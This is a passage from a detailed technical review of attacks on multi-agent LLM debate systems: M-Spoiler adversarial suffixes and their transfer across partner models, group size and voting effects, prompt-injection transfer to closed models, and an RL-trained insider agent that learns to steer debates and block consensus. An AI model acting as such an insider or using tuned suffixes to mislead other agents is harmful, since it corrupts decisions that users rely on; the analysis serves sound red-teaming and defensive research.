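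The results give little support for giving early answers extra weight. Equal weights did nearly as well as 0.6 on average, and the setting that favoured the first answer most did worst. The anchoring argument may still be right about how debates unfold. A suffix does need to secure the first answer, but the search may already manage that without the extra weight, since a failed first answer also tends to raise the loss on the second.

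Even at the lowest value of $\alpha$, M-Spoiler stays about ten points above the baseline on average. One reason may be that $\alpha$ does not change the gradients, so the objection still affects which swaps become candidates. Varying the gradient weights as well would show how much this matters. A test with three rounds would also be useful, since $\alpha$ would then divide the weight among more answers.

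### An estimate of the noise

The baseline columns are more informative than they look, because $\alpha$ should have no effect on them. With a single round, the weighted average contains one term, and the weight cancels:

$$\omega_{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{\alpha^{0}\mathcal{L}_0}{\alpha^{0}}=\mathcal{L}_0$$

The baseline's success rate against Llama 2 ranges from 21.5% to 29.9%, probably because Liu and colleagues reran the same method four times and the results differed by chance. This is an inference, as they do not comment on the variation. If it is correct, the spread shows roughly how much a reported rate can vary when the method stays the same. The spread is 8.3 points for Llama 2, about four for Vicuna and Mistral, just under three for Guanaco, and about two or less for Llama 3 and Qwen2.

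The paper's error figures look too small given how much the averages vary between settings. For the baseline against Llama 2, the standard deviation across three seeds is 1.0 point at the default setting, but the average is four points higher at two of the other settings and four points lower at the third. Three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

A second pair of results supports the same conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, Qwen2 and Guanaco wrongly called harmful requests safe in 2.5% of cases without any suffix. In their comparison of tasks, the rate for the same pair and kind of request is 9.2%. The requests may have differed between the two tests, but the standard deviation is about one percentage point in both.

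Given how much the baseline varied between reruns, the first simulated objection had a reliable effect on Llama 2 and Llama 3, adding 26 and 21 points. The third round's effect on Mistral is also reliable. The two later changes for Llama 2, about six points each, are within its baseline range. The changes for Vicuna are somewhat larger than its range and may be real. Guanaco's fall of 5.6 points is larger than its baseline range but not larger than the gap between its two rates without a suffix, so it is weak evidence that a third round lowers attack success.

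The averages over all partners are steadier. The baseline's averages differ by about two points across the four runs, which is more than the critical agent's entire average contribution or the advantage of 0.6 over equal weights. The average gain from the third round is about three times that difference. All of these ranges may be too narrow for M-Spoiler, because its search depends on generated replies and its results varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points against Llama 2 with $\alpha$ at 0.45.

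The headline results also have a mild selection effect. The default value of 0.6 has the highest average of the four, and Liu and colleagues appear to have chosen it using the same results they report as the main finding. A value chosen in advance would probably have scored a point or two lower, a difference much smaller than the overall advantage over the baseline.

### Simulated rounds and real rounds

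The attacker chooses how many rounds to simulate during tuning, but whoever built the system decides how many rounds the real debate runs. An attacker could therefore tune a suffix on two rounds when the real agents argue for five. Liu and colleagues varied only the number of simulated rounds and do not state how many rounds the real debates ran, so readers cannot tell whether the three-round suffixes did better because they matched the length of the real debates more closely.

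Other studies have varied the length of real debates under attack, though none used a suffix tuned on simulated rounds. *MADBench* ran debates of one, two and three rounds with colluding agents and found roughly the same attack success each time. In its one-round tests, with three of five agents colluding, only 3.3% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The colluders mostly succeeded by influencing the model that reads the final answers. Extra rounds give an attacker more chances to persuade other agents, but this matters little if those agents rarely change their answers. An M-Spoiler suffix controls only one agent, which has to persuade its partner, so the attack's success could depend more on the length of the debate.

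The closest parallel is an experiment by Ju and colleagues, who trained an insider in simulated games of at most ten rounds. The honest agents start at random points on a line and try to gather at one of those points, while the insider tries to keep them apart. The attack remained effective without retraining in real games of up to 50 rounds, even though the honest agents had far more chances to agree. A policy tuned on short exchanges can therefore keep working in much longer ones. But the insider, unlike a fixed suffix, can adapt its messages during the game.

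*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested how often one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could persuade another, GPT-5.4 mini, to shift its position. The success rate rose at each step from 8 turns to 16, 32 and 64. The paper describes the effect as levelling off near 64 turns, but no longer exchanges were tested, so the gains were shrinking but may not have stopped. The pilot covered only this pair of models.

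Debates about ordinary questions tend to settle much sooner. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 difficult science questions, and the share on which all three agreed rose sharply at first and had largely levelled off by the fourth round. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an earlier study in which agents usually agreed within two to three rounds. *RedDebate* (2025), in which agents discuss how to answer requests designed to provoke unsafe replies, found little improvement in safety or agreement after three rounds.

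If the debates that M-Spoiler attacks settle as quickly, a suffix that still works after two or three simulated objections may not have to withstand any more in the real debate. Simulating more rounds would then make the search harder without better preparing the target for the real debate. The useful number of rounds would also depend on the partner, because some concede sooner than others. This would fit the results for Llama 3, where attack success rose a lot with the first objection but did not rise with the second, and for Mistral, where most of the gain came with the second.

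Studies of accuracy disagree on whether extra rounds of debate correct mistakes. *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports gains of two to three points for every five additional rounds of standard debate. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy fell as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten. These results don't show whether longer debates would help agents recover from an attack in which a suffix holds the target to the wrong answer. A longer debate also gives that target more turns to repeat the answer.

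### Finding where the gain stops

Liu and colleagues report nothing beyond three simulated rounds, and no single extrapolation fits their results. The average success rate rises by 12 points from one round to two and by 6.5 from two to three, so it appears to be leveling off. Without Mistral, the increases are 13.5 and 2.3 points, and the curve is already nearly flat. For Mistral alone, they are 5 and 28 points, and the curve is still getting steeper.

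To find the limit, an experiment would have to vary the numbers of simulated and real rounds independently, for example from one to six simulated rounds and from two to eight real ones. If the best number of simulated rounds rises with the length of the real debate, the benefit comes from matching the two. If it stays the same, the extra objections make the suffix more robust in general, until there are too many for the search to handle. The experiment should compare the versions both at equal compute and after each search has run until its loss stops falling, since the current 500-step limit does not separate these two comparisons. It would also need new test questions, and many more than three seeds to detect differences of five points.

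Recording every agent's answer after each round would show why a suffix fails. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) does this in five-round debates with one adversarial agent, tracking when honest agents change their answers. Some of its analyses include only questions on which the adversary began with a wrong answer. For M-Spoiler, the same records would distinguish suffixes that never get the target to start with the attacker's answer from those that do, but whose target abandons that answer after an objection. Further simulated rounds could help only the second kind. The records could also be used to test the anchoring argument, by measuring how often a target that starts with the correct answer later switches to the attacker's.

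## How far the suffix transfers to agents the attacker never saw

In nearly all the results so far, the attacker knew Qwen2. Liu and colleagues also tuned suffixes on five other small open models and tested each set with each of the six models as the partner agent. As before, the attack succeeded only if both agents agreed that a harmful request was safe.

### Six targets and six partners

Each row of the table is a target model that the attacker knew, and each column is a partner. Each cell gives two success rates in per cent, first for the one-turn baseline and then for M-Spoiler with two simulated rounds.

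| Target | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2 | Mistral | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.4 → 87.5 | 12.9 → 43.8 | 6.4 → 13.9 | 2.3 → 11.8 | 2.3 → 4.2 | 4.2 → 9.7 |
| Llama 3 | 4.2 → 15.2 | 100 → 100 | 0.7 → 5.8 | 2.8 → 20.1 | 8.3 → 30.1 | 2.1 → 6.4 |
| Vicuna | 42.2 → 56.5 | 44.2 → 63.2 | 83.0 → 79.8 | 14.1 → 19.3 | 6.3 → 16.7 | 7.6 → 11.5 |
| Qwen2 | 25.7 → 57.6 | 72.9 → 96.5 | 6.6 → 7.6 | 95.8 → 98.6 | 15.3 → 20.1 | 6.9 → 15.3 |
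| Mistral | 52.1 → 78.5 | 72.2 → 97.2 | 9.0 → 13.2 | 27.8 → 61.8 | 100 → 100 | 15.3 → 27.1 |
| Guanaco | 20.8 → 70.8 | 27.1 → 75.2 | 6.3 → 8.3 | 20.8 → 52.1 | 6.3 → 20.8 | 85.4 → 97.9 |

When the partner was a second copy of the target, M-Spoiler succeeded in 94% of debates on average. Its average fell to 34% in the 30 pairs of different models, where the baseline averaged 18%. M-Spoiler beat the baseline in all 30 pairs, so the benefit of simulating an objection does not depend on Qwen2 being the target.

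The success rate depended heavily on the partner model. Suffixes tuned on Qwen2 succeeded in 96.5% of debates with Llama 3 and 7.6% with Vicuna. Averaged over the five other targets, the rate was 75% with Llama 3 as the partner, 56% with Llama 2, 33% with Qwen2, 18% with Mistral, 14% with Guanaco and 10% with Vicuna. The attacker cannot predict this difference from the simulation, because a finished suffix has the same loss whether the partner will be Llama 3 or Vicuna.

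The results also depended on the target model. Suffixes tuned on Mistral averaged 56% with the five other partners, while those tuned on Llama 3 averaged under 16%. Liu and colleagues' headline rates would have been higher if Mistral had been the default target.

Many pairs appear in the table twice, once with each agent as the target, and the attack's success rate can depend heavily on which one is targeted. Qwen2 and Llama 3 settled on the attacker's answer in 96.5% of debates when the suffix came from Qwen2, but in 20.1% when it came from Llama 3. For Mistral and Llama 2, the rates were 78.5% and 4.2%. Speaking order may contribute to these gaps. The target answers first in the debates that Liu and colleagues print, and if it always did, swapping the target also swapped the order.

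### Why the partner makes such a difference

Liu and colleagues do not explain Vicuna's low rates, but their untargeted results show how the attacks failed. With M-Spoiler suffixes tuned on Qwen2, the pair ended on the correct answer in 78% of debates with Vicuna, 65% with Guanaco and 50% with Mistral, but in only 5% with Llama 2 and 1% with Llama 3.

Qwen2 received the same suffixes in all these tests, and two copies of it almost always settled on the wrong answer. It therefore probably began most of its debates with Vicuna on the wrong answer and then abandoned it. If so, Vicuna resisted persuasion and its replies also changed Qwen2's answer, although M-Spoiler had tuned the suffix to prevent such a change. A copy of Qwen2 wrote the objections used in tuning, and Vicuna's objections may have differed in length, form or content. Nobody has tested which of these mattered.

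Some models may also change their answers more readily than others when another agent disagrees. This fits Llama 3, which yielded to most targets when it was the partner and often dropped the attacker's answer when it was the target. It fits Vicuna less well, since Vicuna held to the correct answer as a partner but, as the target, ended up agreeing with Qwen2 on the correct answer in about 70% of debates. A correct answer may be easier to defend than a wrong one. Giving each model the same scripted objection, with no suffix in the question, would measure how readily it changes its answer.

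Shared ancestry explains little of how well a suffix transfers. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 with further training, yet a suffix tuned on Llama 2 reached 13.9% with Vicuna and 43.8% with Llama 3. Vicuna's suffixes reached 56.5% with Llama 2, about the same as Qwen2's and well below Mistral's.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of model size. M-Spoiler suffixes tuned on the small Qwen2 succeeded in 57.6%, 51.4% and 60.4% of debates with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With Llama 3, the rate was 96.5% at 8 billion and 89.6% at 70 billion. A large Llama 3 was far easier to mislead than a small Vicuna, so size can't account for the differences between partners.

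The paper suggests that larger models may be more susceptible because developers have trained them heavily to follow instructions. The baseline's rates rose with size in both families, but M-Spoiler's did not. The paper also prints the same standard deviation for both methods for each of the three larger models. This is probably a copying error, and it makes small differences hard to judge.

### Do the partners read the suffix?

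In the film review example, the attacker tunes a suffix on C's model and adds it to the review. If A and B receive the review without the suffix, only C's arguments can mislead them. If they receive the altered review, the suffix may also push them towards Negative before C writes anything.

Liu and colleagues never state outright which of these happened, but the evidence favours the second. Their diagrams place the altered question above the whole exchange, and their combined objective scores every agent on the same altered input. Their tests with no known agent also support it. Those systems contained no copy of Qwen2, so a suffix tuned on Qwen2 could have an effect only if some other agent read it.

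If both agents read the suffix, that would also help explain the high success rates between copies of one model. The baseline's suffixes succeeded in 95.8% of debates between two copies of Qwen2, even though the baseline doesn't prepare the target for an objection. The suffix probably misled both copies directly, so neither objected.

The attacker knows only one agent, but the altered text reaches the whole group. A high success rate can therefore reflect ordinary transfer of the suffix to the partner's model, persuasion by the targeted agent, or both. Many debating systems send a user's question to every agent, so the tests are realistic for them. If only one agent reads the document that carries the suffix, that agent can mislead the others only by persuading them, and the published rates may be too high.

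In the successful M-Spoiler debate described earlier, the target persuades its partner. The partner first labels the request harmful despite the suffix, then adopts the target's claim that the request was a joke. Liu and colleagues chose this debate as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. The partners' first answers in all the debates would show that, as would a test that gave the suffix to the target alone, but the paper reports neither.

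### Knowing none, one or both of the agents

Liu and colleagues compared attackers who knew neither agent, one agent or both, to measure how much that knowledge helped. All the suffixes came from Qwen2, and the rates are percentages.

| Known to the attacker | Pair | Baseline | M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | Llama 3 and Vicuna | 0 | 4.2 |
| Neither agent | Llama 3 and Guanaco | 0 | 6.3 |
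| Qwen2 | Qwen2 and Llama 3 | 72.9 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2 | Qwen2 and Llama 2 | 25.7 | 57.6 |
| Both agents | Qwen2 and Llama 2 | 27.3 | 62.2 |
| Both agents | Two copies of Qwen2 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

The paper concludes that the attack works better when the attacker knows more about the agents, but the pairs of agents tested also change with the level of knowledge. Both tests with no known agent include Vicuna or Guanaco, the two hardest partners, while the tests with one known agent include neither model.

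The six-by-six table allows a fairer comparison because it contains the same pairs with one agent known. For these pairs, the attacker's gain from knowing one agent depends heavily on which agent it is. For Llama 3 with Vicuna, M-Spoiler succeeded in 4.2% of debates when the attacker knew neither model, 5.8% when they knew Llama 3 and 63.2% when they knew Vicuna. For Llama 3 with Guanaco, the rates were 6.3%, 6.4% and 75.2%. Knowing Llama 3 raised the success rate by less than 2 points, while knowing its partner raised it by about 60 to 70 points.

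Qwen2 and Llama 2 are the only pair of different models with results for both one and two known agents. The two rates differ by less than the reported spread, which is why a copy of Qwen2 seemed a tolerable substitute for Llama 2. But with only three seeds per condition, the reported spreads are compatible with a true difference of up to about 15 points in favour of the better-informed attacker, or about 6 points the other way.

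The test also makes limited use of the extra knowledge, because the loss still covers only the target's answers. An attacker who could run both models could add a loss on Llama 2's answers and tune the suffix to mislead that model directly. An attacker with full information might therefore exceed the 62.2%, which shows the effect of having a different model write the simulated objections.

The simulation looks weakest when the partner is Vicuna, not Llama 2. Liu and colleagues use Qwen2 and Vicuna as their worked example of an attack with full information, but report no result for that pair. If putting the real Vicuna into the simulation raised the rate well above 7.6%, the copy of Qwen2 would have been a poor substitute for it. If the rate stayed low, something else would be limiting the attack, perhaps an objective that ignores the partner's answers.

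### More agents, more votes against the attacker

Liu and colleagues next added copies of Llama 3, the easiest partner, to a group with a single Qwen2 agent. The last column gives the chance that a particular partner reads the target's reply in a given round, when each agent reads one randomly chosen reply. All figures are percentages except the number of agents.

| Agents in total | Baseline | M-Spoiler | Chance of reading the target's reply |
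|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9 | 96.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 64.6 | 50 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 54.9 | 33 |
| 6 | 30.6 | 35.4 | 20 |
| 11 | 14.6 | 22.2 | 10 |
| 21 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 5 |
| 51 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 2 |
| 101 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 1 |

The drop from two agents to three is striking because, with three, the attacker needs to sway only one of the two Llama 3 partners. If each partner had given way as often as in the two-agent debates, at least one would almost always have done so. But in a group of three, each partner reads the target's reply only half the time. Otherwise it reads the other partner, which will often be defending the correct answer.

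Voting explains much of the later decline. Suppose that the target always gives the attacker's answer, and that each of $n$ partners ends on it independently with probability $q$. If the attacker needs at least $m$ of them, the chance of success is

$$P=\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}$$

With three agents, $n$ is 2 and $m$ is 1, so the observed 64.6% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.4. The attacker needs about half of the partners to follow, however large the group is. Because each has only a 40% chance of following, reaching half by luck becomes less likely as the group grows. The formula gives 38% for eleven agents and 3% for 101.

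The actual rates at first fell faster than the formula predicts, to 22.2% with eleven agents, probably because the target's reply reached a smaller share of the partners. They then fell more slowly than predicted. Copies of one model that read the same question tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent.

The result with 101 agents also suggests that the partners read the suffix. On average, only one of the 100 partners reads the target's reply in each round. Even if every agent that read the wrong answer adopted it and none ever switched back, the number holding it could at most roughly double each round, so reaching a majority would take about seven rounds. Liu and colleagues do not state how long the debates were, but persuasion starting from one agent is unlikely to explain a success rate of 9.4%. More plausibly, the suffix misled most of the Llama 3 agents from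 the start on a few requests.

The same result limits how strong that direct effect can be. If the suffix had misled most copies of Llama 3 on many more requests, large groups would have failed more often. With one Llama 3 agent, the rate was 96.5%, so the target's arguments probably account for much of that rate. The suffix may still have misled a minority of copies on many other requests, or made them easier to persuade.

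Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to majority voting and to the attacker manipulating only one agent. If every agent read the suffix, the second reason needs rewording, because the attacker altered every agent's input but tuned the suffix to only one agent's model.

The make-up of a group mattered at least as much as its size. M-Spoiler succeeded in 54.9% of cases with three Llama 3 partners, but in 14.6% when the partners were one Llama 3, one Llama 2 and one Vicuna. In groups of six, it succeeded in 35.4% of cases with Qwen2 and five copies of Llama 3, and in 13.7% with one agent from each of the six models. With Guanaco and Vicuna as the two partners, it did slightly worse than the baseline, at 7.1% against 10.4%.

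### When a third of the agents share the target's model

The trend reversed when the number of agents running the known model grew with the group. For this test, Liu and colleagues tuned the suffixes on Llama 2 rather than Qwen2. Llama 2 ran one-third of the agents at every group size, and Llama 3 and Vicuna ran the rest. M-Spoiler's success rate rose from 57.5% with three agents to 72.5% with fifteen. The baseline's rose from 52.5% to 57.5%, an increase about as large as the reported spread.

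They describe this as the attack becoming more infectious in a larger group, but majority voting can produce the increase without any extra spreading. In a group of three, if the single Llama 2 agent gives the attacker's answer, one of the other two agents (50%) must also give it to form a majority. In a group of fifteen, a majority is eight votes, so if all five Llama 2 agents give the attacker's answer, only three of the other ten (30%) must do the same.

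By the same formula, a success rate of 57.5% with three agents implies that each of the other agents follows with a probability of about 0.35. If at least three of ten others must follow, that probability gives a success rate of about 73%, almost exactly the observed figure. The calculation fits the baseline less well, giving about 65% instead of 57.5%. It also assumes that Llama 3 and Vicuna are equally easy to mislead, although they were not in the two-agent tests.

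Adding agents therefore does not automatically make the group safer. It forces the attacker to win more votes from models they did not tune on if the new agents run those models, but extra copies of the known model add votes that a single suffix can win together. The experiment covers only one mix of models at two sizes, so it can't show how large the known model's share must be before adding agents helps the attacker.

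### Other tasks and their errors without an attack

Without a suffix, the pairs rarely misjudged harmful requests, but some of the other tasks were much harder for them. The table shows the percentage of items on which the pair gave the attacker's answer with no suffix, a baseline suffix and an M-Spoiler suffix. In each pair, Qwen2 is the target and the partner is Llama 3 or Vicuna.

| Task | Llama 3: none | Baseline | M-Spoiler | Vicuna: none | Baseline | M-Spoiler |
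|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0 | 72.9 | 96.5 | 0 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Film reviews | 11.7 | 97.9 | 100 | 5.8 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Grammar | 25.0 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Textual entailment | 75.8 | 100 | 97.9 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| Equivalent questions | 38.3 | 93.8 | 97.9 | 24.2 | 43.8 | 75.0 |
| Algebra | 0 | 68.8 | 81.3 | 26.9 | 75.6 | 85.4 |
| School mathematics | 0 | 12.1 | 24.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 19.7 |

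Textual entailment is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With Llama 3 as the partner, M-Spoiler's 97.9%, one of its highest results, overstates the suffix's effect. The pair already gave the attacker's answer on 75.8% of items without any suffix, so the attack could have changed the outcome on little more than a fifth of them. With Vicuna, the baseline suffix had no visible effect, and M-Spoiler added only five points. Counting only items that the pair gets right without a suffix, as *MADBench* does, would remove this problem.

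The labels for this task also look wrong. The paper lists 15 items on which the second sentence supposedly follows from the first, and in most of them it does not. One passage gives an estimate of about 1,100 wild giant pandas in up to 32 separate populations, and the sentence that supposedly follows puts the number of wild pandas at 32. The attacker wants the agents to answer that the second sentence does not follow, which is correct here. If the rest of the set is similar, the 75.8% mostly counts correct answers, and the attack made the pair of agents more accurate. The printed instructions for later rounds also call for the grammar task's labels.

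The grammar results have a similar problem. It isn't clear which answer was wrong, so a success rate of 100% means little. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's goal in one place as passing off bad sentences as acceptable, and in another as getting good sentences rejected. Their list of acceptable sentences also includes the ungrammatical "The bird give the worm a tug."

Film reviews give firmer evidence, because the pairs were usually right without a suffix and usually wrong with one. M-Spoiler succeeded on 87.5% of film reviews when Vicuna was the partner, although Vicuna had seemed almost immune on harmful requests. On algebra, the attack's success rate was slightly higher with Vicuna than with Llama 3. Vicuna therefore can't be hard to mislead in general, and something about how it handles harmful requests in particular must make it resistant there.

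School mathematics is the strictest test of whether a suffix can impose a particular answer, because no pair of models ever produced the attacker's fixed number without an attack. M-Spoiler produced that number in 88.3% of debates between two copies of Qwen2, but in only 16% to 32% of debates between Qwen2 and the other five partners. With each of those five, its rate was still at least about twice the baseline's.

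Liu and colleagues also ran the default task in CAMEL, an existing framework for building systems of communicating agents. M-Spoiler had a higher success rate than the baseline both for two copies of Qwen2 (86.7% versus 80.0%) and for Qwen2 with Llama 3 (67.7% versus 58.9%). However, its rate with Llama 3 was almost 29 points lower than under the usual debate protocol. The percentages are consistent with a smaller set of 30 inputs scored three times, so some of the drop may come from the choice of inputs.

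The paper presents CAMEL as a more complex communication topology, but both test systems had only two agents and therefore a single link between them. The test shows that the attack still works when the software runs the conversation differently. It does not cover networks in which some agents never receive messages from others.

### What is known about current closed models

All nine models in the M-Spoiler experiments have public weights. An attacker can't compute gradients on a closed model offered only as a service, so this attack could include such a model only as a partner. Liu and colleagues didn't test any closed partners, so the best available evidence on transfer to closed models comes from attacks on single models.

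Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report the most relevant tests in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They studied agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent retrieves, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. They used GCG to tune strings of tokens around the instruction on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tried the same strings on seven other models. They kept only test cases in which the string had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. The table gives success rates in per cent for strings tuned on one task and on many tasks at once.

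| Model | Tuned on one task | Tuned on many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used for tuning | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times as large, but lost nearly all of it on models outside the family. The closed models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The task also differs from a debate because an agent must take a specific action rather than choose a label.

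Older closed models were sometimes much easier targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tuned a single suffix on Vicuna and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It beat earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, but its success rates on those models were still low. Strong transfer to one closed model is therefore poor evidence that a suffix will transfer well to another.

A closed model that resists transferred suffixes can still be vulnerable to attacks that query it directly. Hofer and colleagues also had GPT-5 write injections in ordinary language and revise them in response to the target's behaviour. Against GPT-5, these succeeded in less than 5% of runs, but the best version worked at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed attacks on agents, likewise found that a model that reliably refuses plainly harmful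 requests does not necessarily withstand adversarial ones, though they ran their own experiments only on two small open models.

Transfer between open models is also hard to predict. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes tuned on Llama 3.2, the more strongly safety-trained model, transferred to a Qwen model better than Qwen suffixes transferred to Llama. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes tuned on Llama 3 8B transferred best to other architectures. But in the M-Spoiler debates, suffixes tuned on Llama 3 did worst with unfamiliar partners, and those tuned on Qwen2 worked far better with Llama 3 than Llama 3 suffixes did with Qwen2.

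The model versions and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that success in a debate depends on more than suffix transfer. A suffix tuned on Llama 3 may transfer well to other models and still fail in a group because Llama 3 abandons the wrong answer when its partner objects.

The attacker may not have the exact target model either. *Snare* found almost no transfer in either direction between open models and versions of them with a defensive adapter, a small set of additional trained weights. Knowing the base model may therefore not be enough to find a suffix that transfers. Ordinary fine-tuning may not have the same effect, however, because this adapter is designed to disrupt the search for suffixes.

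These studies suggest that in a debate between a known open model and a current closed one, the suffix would have little direct effect on the closed model. They leave open whether the target could persuade its closed partner, which would not require the suffix to transfer. In the pilot in *Inter-Agent Influence*, one recent closed model shifted another's position over a long exchange, but the persuader was not a small open model held to a wrong answer by a suffix. A direct test would pair such a target with a closed partner and run each debate twice, once with the suffix in both agents' inputs and once with it only in the target's.

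## Learning to simulate the other agents from their transcripts

M-Spoiler's stubborn agent never changes its answer, so a search against it can reward the target for keeping its own answer but not for persuading the other agent. To tune for persuasion, an attacker needs simulated agents that sometimes change their answers, and for the same reasons the real ones do. In a November 2026 preprint, Ju and colleagues built such a simulation from transcripts of past debates.

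Their attacker is an insider that writes its own messages, so there is no suffix to tune. They instead tune a policy, which here means the language model that writes those messages. The insider knows the topology and, by default, the other agents' instructions, but can't run their models. In the film review example, the insider would take C's place, read what A and B had written, and then write the case for Negative itself.

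### From transcripts to a simulated group

An agent's reply depends on what it has read so far, namely its instructions, the question and the messages that reached it. A transcript therefore splits into many training examples, each of which pairs an agent's context $h$ with the message $m$ and decision $y$ that followed. Ju and colleagues train a small language model $W_\theta$ to give the recorded replies as high a probability as possible:

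$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(h,m,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log W_\theta(m,y\mid h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, which this training changes. M-Spoiler also uses the log-probability of a desired output, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

The trained model then replaces every honest agent. One copy receives what A has read and generates A's next message and label, and another does the same for B. A program passes the messages along the known topology and starts the next round, so the attacker can run whole debates without using the real system.

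The attacker can also read off how likely the simulated A was to answer Negative, which the real A's answers don't reveal.

In the main experiments, the honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B and the simulation on Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model from the same family. The debate simulation learned from 138,336 replies in 11,528 debates. In some of those debates, the fourth agent was malicious and followed written instructions. All the training data for the second case study, a consensus game, came from games with such an agent. Logs of normal operation would not include a malicious agent, so a real insider might first have to attack clumsily to collect suitable transcripts. Ju and colleagues report no language-model simulation trained only on attack-free logs.

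### Predicting decisions without reading messages

A simulation could use less compute by ignoring the text and predicting only what each agent will decide. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) does roughly this with a small neural network that receives the agents' positions and behavioural traits and predicts where each honest agent will move next. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) had earlier built a partial model of a single listener by training a module to predict how far an opponent agrees with possible objections to a claim.

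Ju and colleagues compared several predictors on 10,800 recorded replies, all from the second round or later. Honest agents generate replies with some randomness, so even the real model does not always repeat its decision when given the same context twice. How often it matches its own recorded answer is the practical ceiling for a predictor. Figures in the table are percentages.

| Predictor | Next answer correct | Correct when the agent changed its answer | Final answer correct after simulating from round one |
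|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent, sampled again | 84.7 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Learned simulation | 82.7 | 65.5 | 77.7 |
| Same small model, untrained | 79.0 | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Belief model with scored messages | 76.3 | 45.4 | – |
| Decisions only | 72.0 | 46.1 | – |
| Previous round's majority | 76.3 | 26.6 | – |

The belief model tracks each agent's confidence in every option. The only information it takes from a message is a score of which option the message favours. Neither this model nor the decision-only model generates text, so they cannot produce the next round of a debate.

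Most honest agents keep their answer from one round to the next, which is why predicting the previous majority answer scores 76.3%. An attacker cares about the replies in which an agent switches, and on those the learned simulation scores about 20 points higher than the two models that write no messages. The decision-only model's accuracy fell from about 80% in debates without an attack to 69% in debates with one. Ju and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's inability to read the insider's text, but it had also trained only on attack-free debates, so unfamiliarity with an insider may explain part of the drop.

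The learned simulation was least accurate before the agents had discussed anything. In debate, it correctly predicted 50.6% of opening answers, against a ceiling of 58.4%. In the consensus game, its overall accuracy was 69.2%, against a ceiling of 71.0%.

A simulation can predict single replies well but still diverge from the real agents over a whole exchange. The consensus game allows a check for this because Ju and colleagues ran the same attacks on the simulated and real groups. Under each of six attacks, their agreement rates differed by less than three percentage points. Without an attack, they differed by 14 points (31.5% simulated, 45.8% real). That gap would be consistent with a simulation trained only on games with an attacker, but the spread between runs was about nine points, so chance could account for some of it.

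### How the insider learns to write

The insider's policy starts as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small model prompted to argue for a chosen wrong answer. For debate, Ju and colleagues improve it in stages.

The model first writes several arguments at points taken from old transcripts. The simulation scores each argument by estimating how it would shift the honest agents. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the arguments that scored well and less likely to produce those that scored badly.

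The policy then takes part in simulated debates and learns by reinforcement, which means that training makes choices more likely when they lead to reward. Leaving out small penalties for garbled or overlong text, the reward in round $t$ is

$$r_t=r^{\text{end}}_t+\big(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the average probability that an honest agent gives the wrong answer the insider wants. The term $r^{\text{end}}_t$ is zero until the debate is over. It is then +1 if the majority chose the insider's answer, −1 if the majority was right, and zero otherwise. Suppose that A and B give Negative probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 before C's message, and 0.3 and 0.5 after it. $\Phi$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the policy earns 0.2 in that round even if both agents still answer Positive.

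After 6,400 simulated debates, training continues with 2,882 live debates in the real group. At each of its turns, the policy generates eight candidate messages, and the simulation ranks them. Training on the highest- and lowest-ranked messages from each set makes the policy more likely to produce a high-ranking message on the first attempt. In the final tests, the insider again generates eight messages per turn and sends the one the simulation ranks highest, a step Ju and colleagues call planning.

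### Preventing agreement

In the consensus game, which Chen and colleagues devised in 2023, agents start at random whole numbers from 0 to 20. In each round, every agent writes a short message and chooses a new position. The three honest agents have ten rounds to gather on one number. One has instructions in its profile to stay close to its current position, another has instructions to follow others, and the third has a neutral profile. The first profile is called "stubborn", as is M-Spoiler's simulated opponent, but it belongs to a real member of the group and is unrelated to that opponent.

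The insider cut the rate of agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%, averaged over five runs of 200 games. An insider that learned nothing and just moved to the end of the line farthest from the others cut the rate to 24.4%, about two-thirds of the full drop. A trained version that learned only where to stand, while another model supplied the words, did little better, at 23.2%. The rate fell to 14.0% when the policy learned its messages and positions together. The two trained versions used different learning algorithms, so the wording may not account for the whole nine-point difference between them.

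### Steering a debate to a wrong answer

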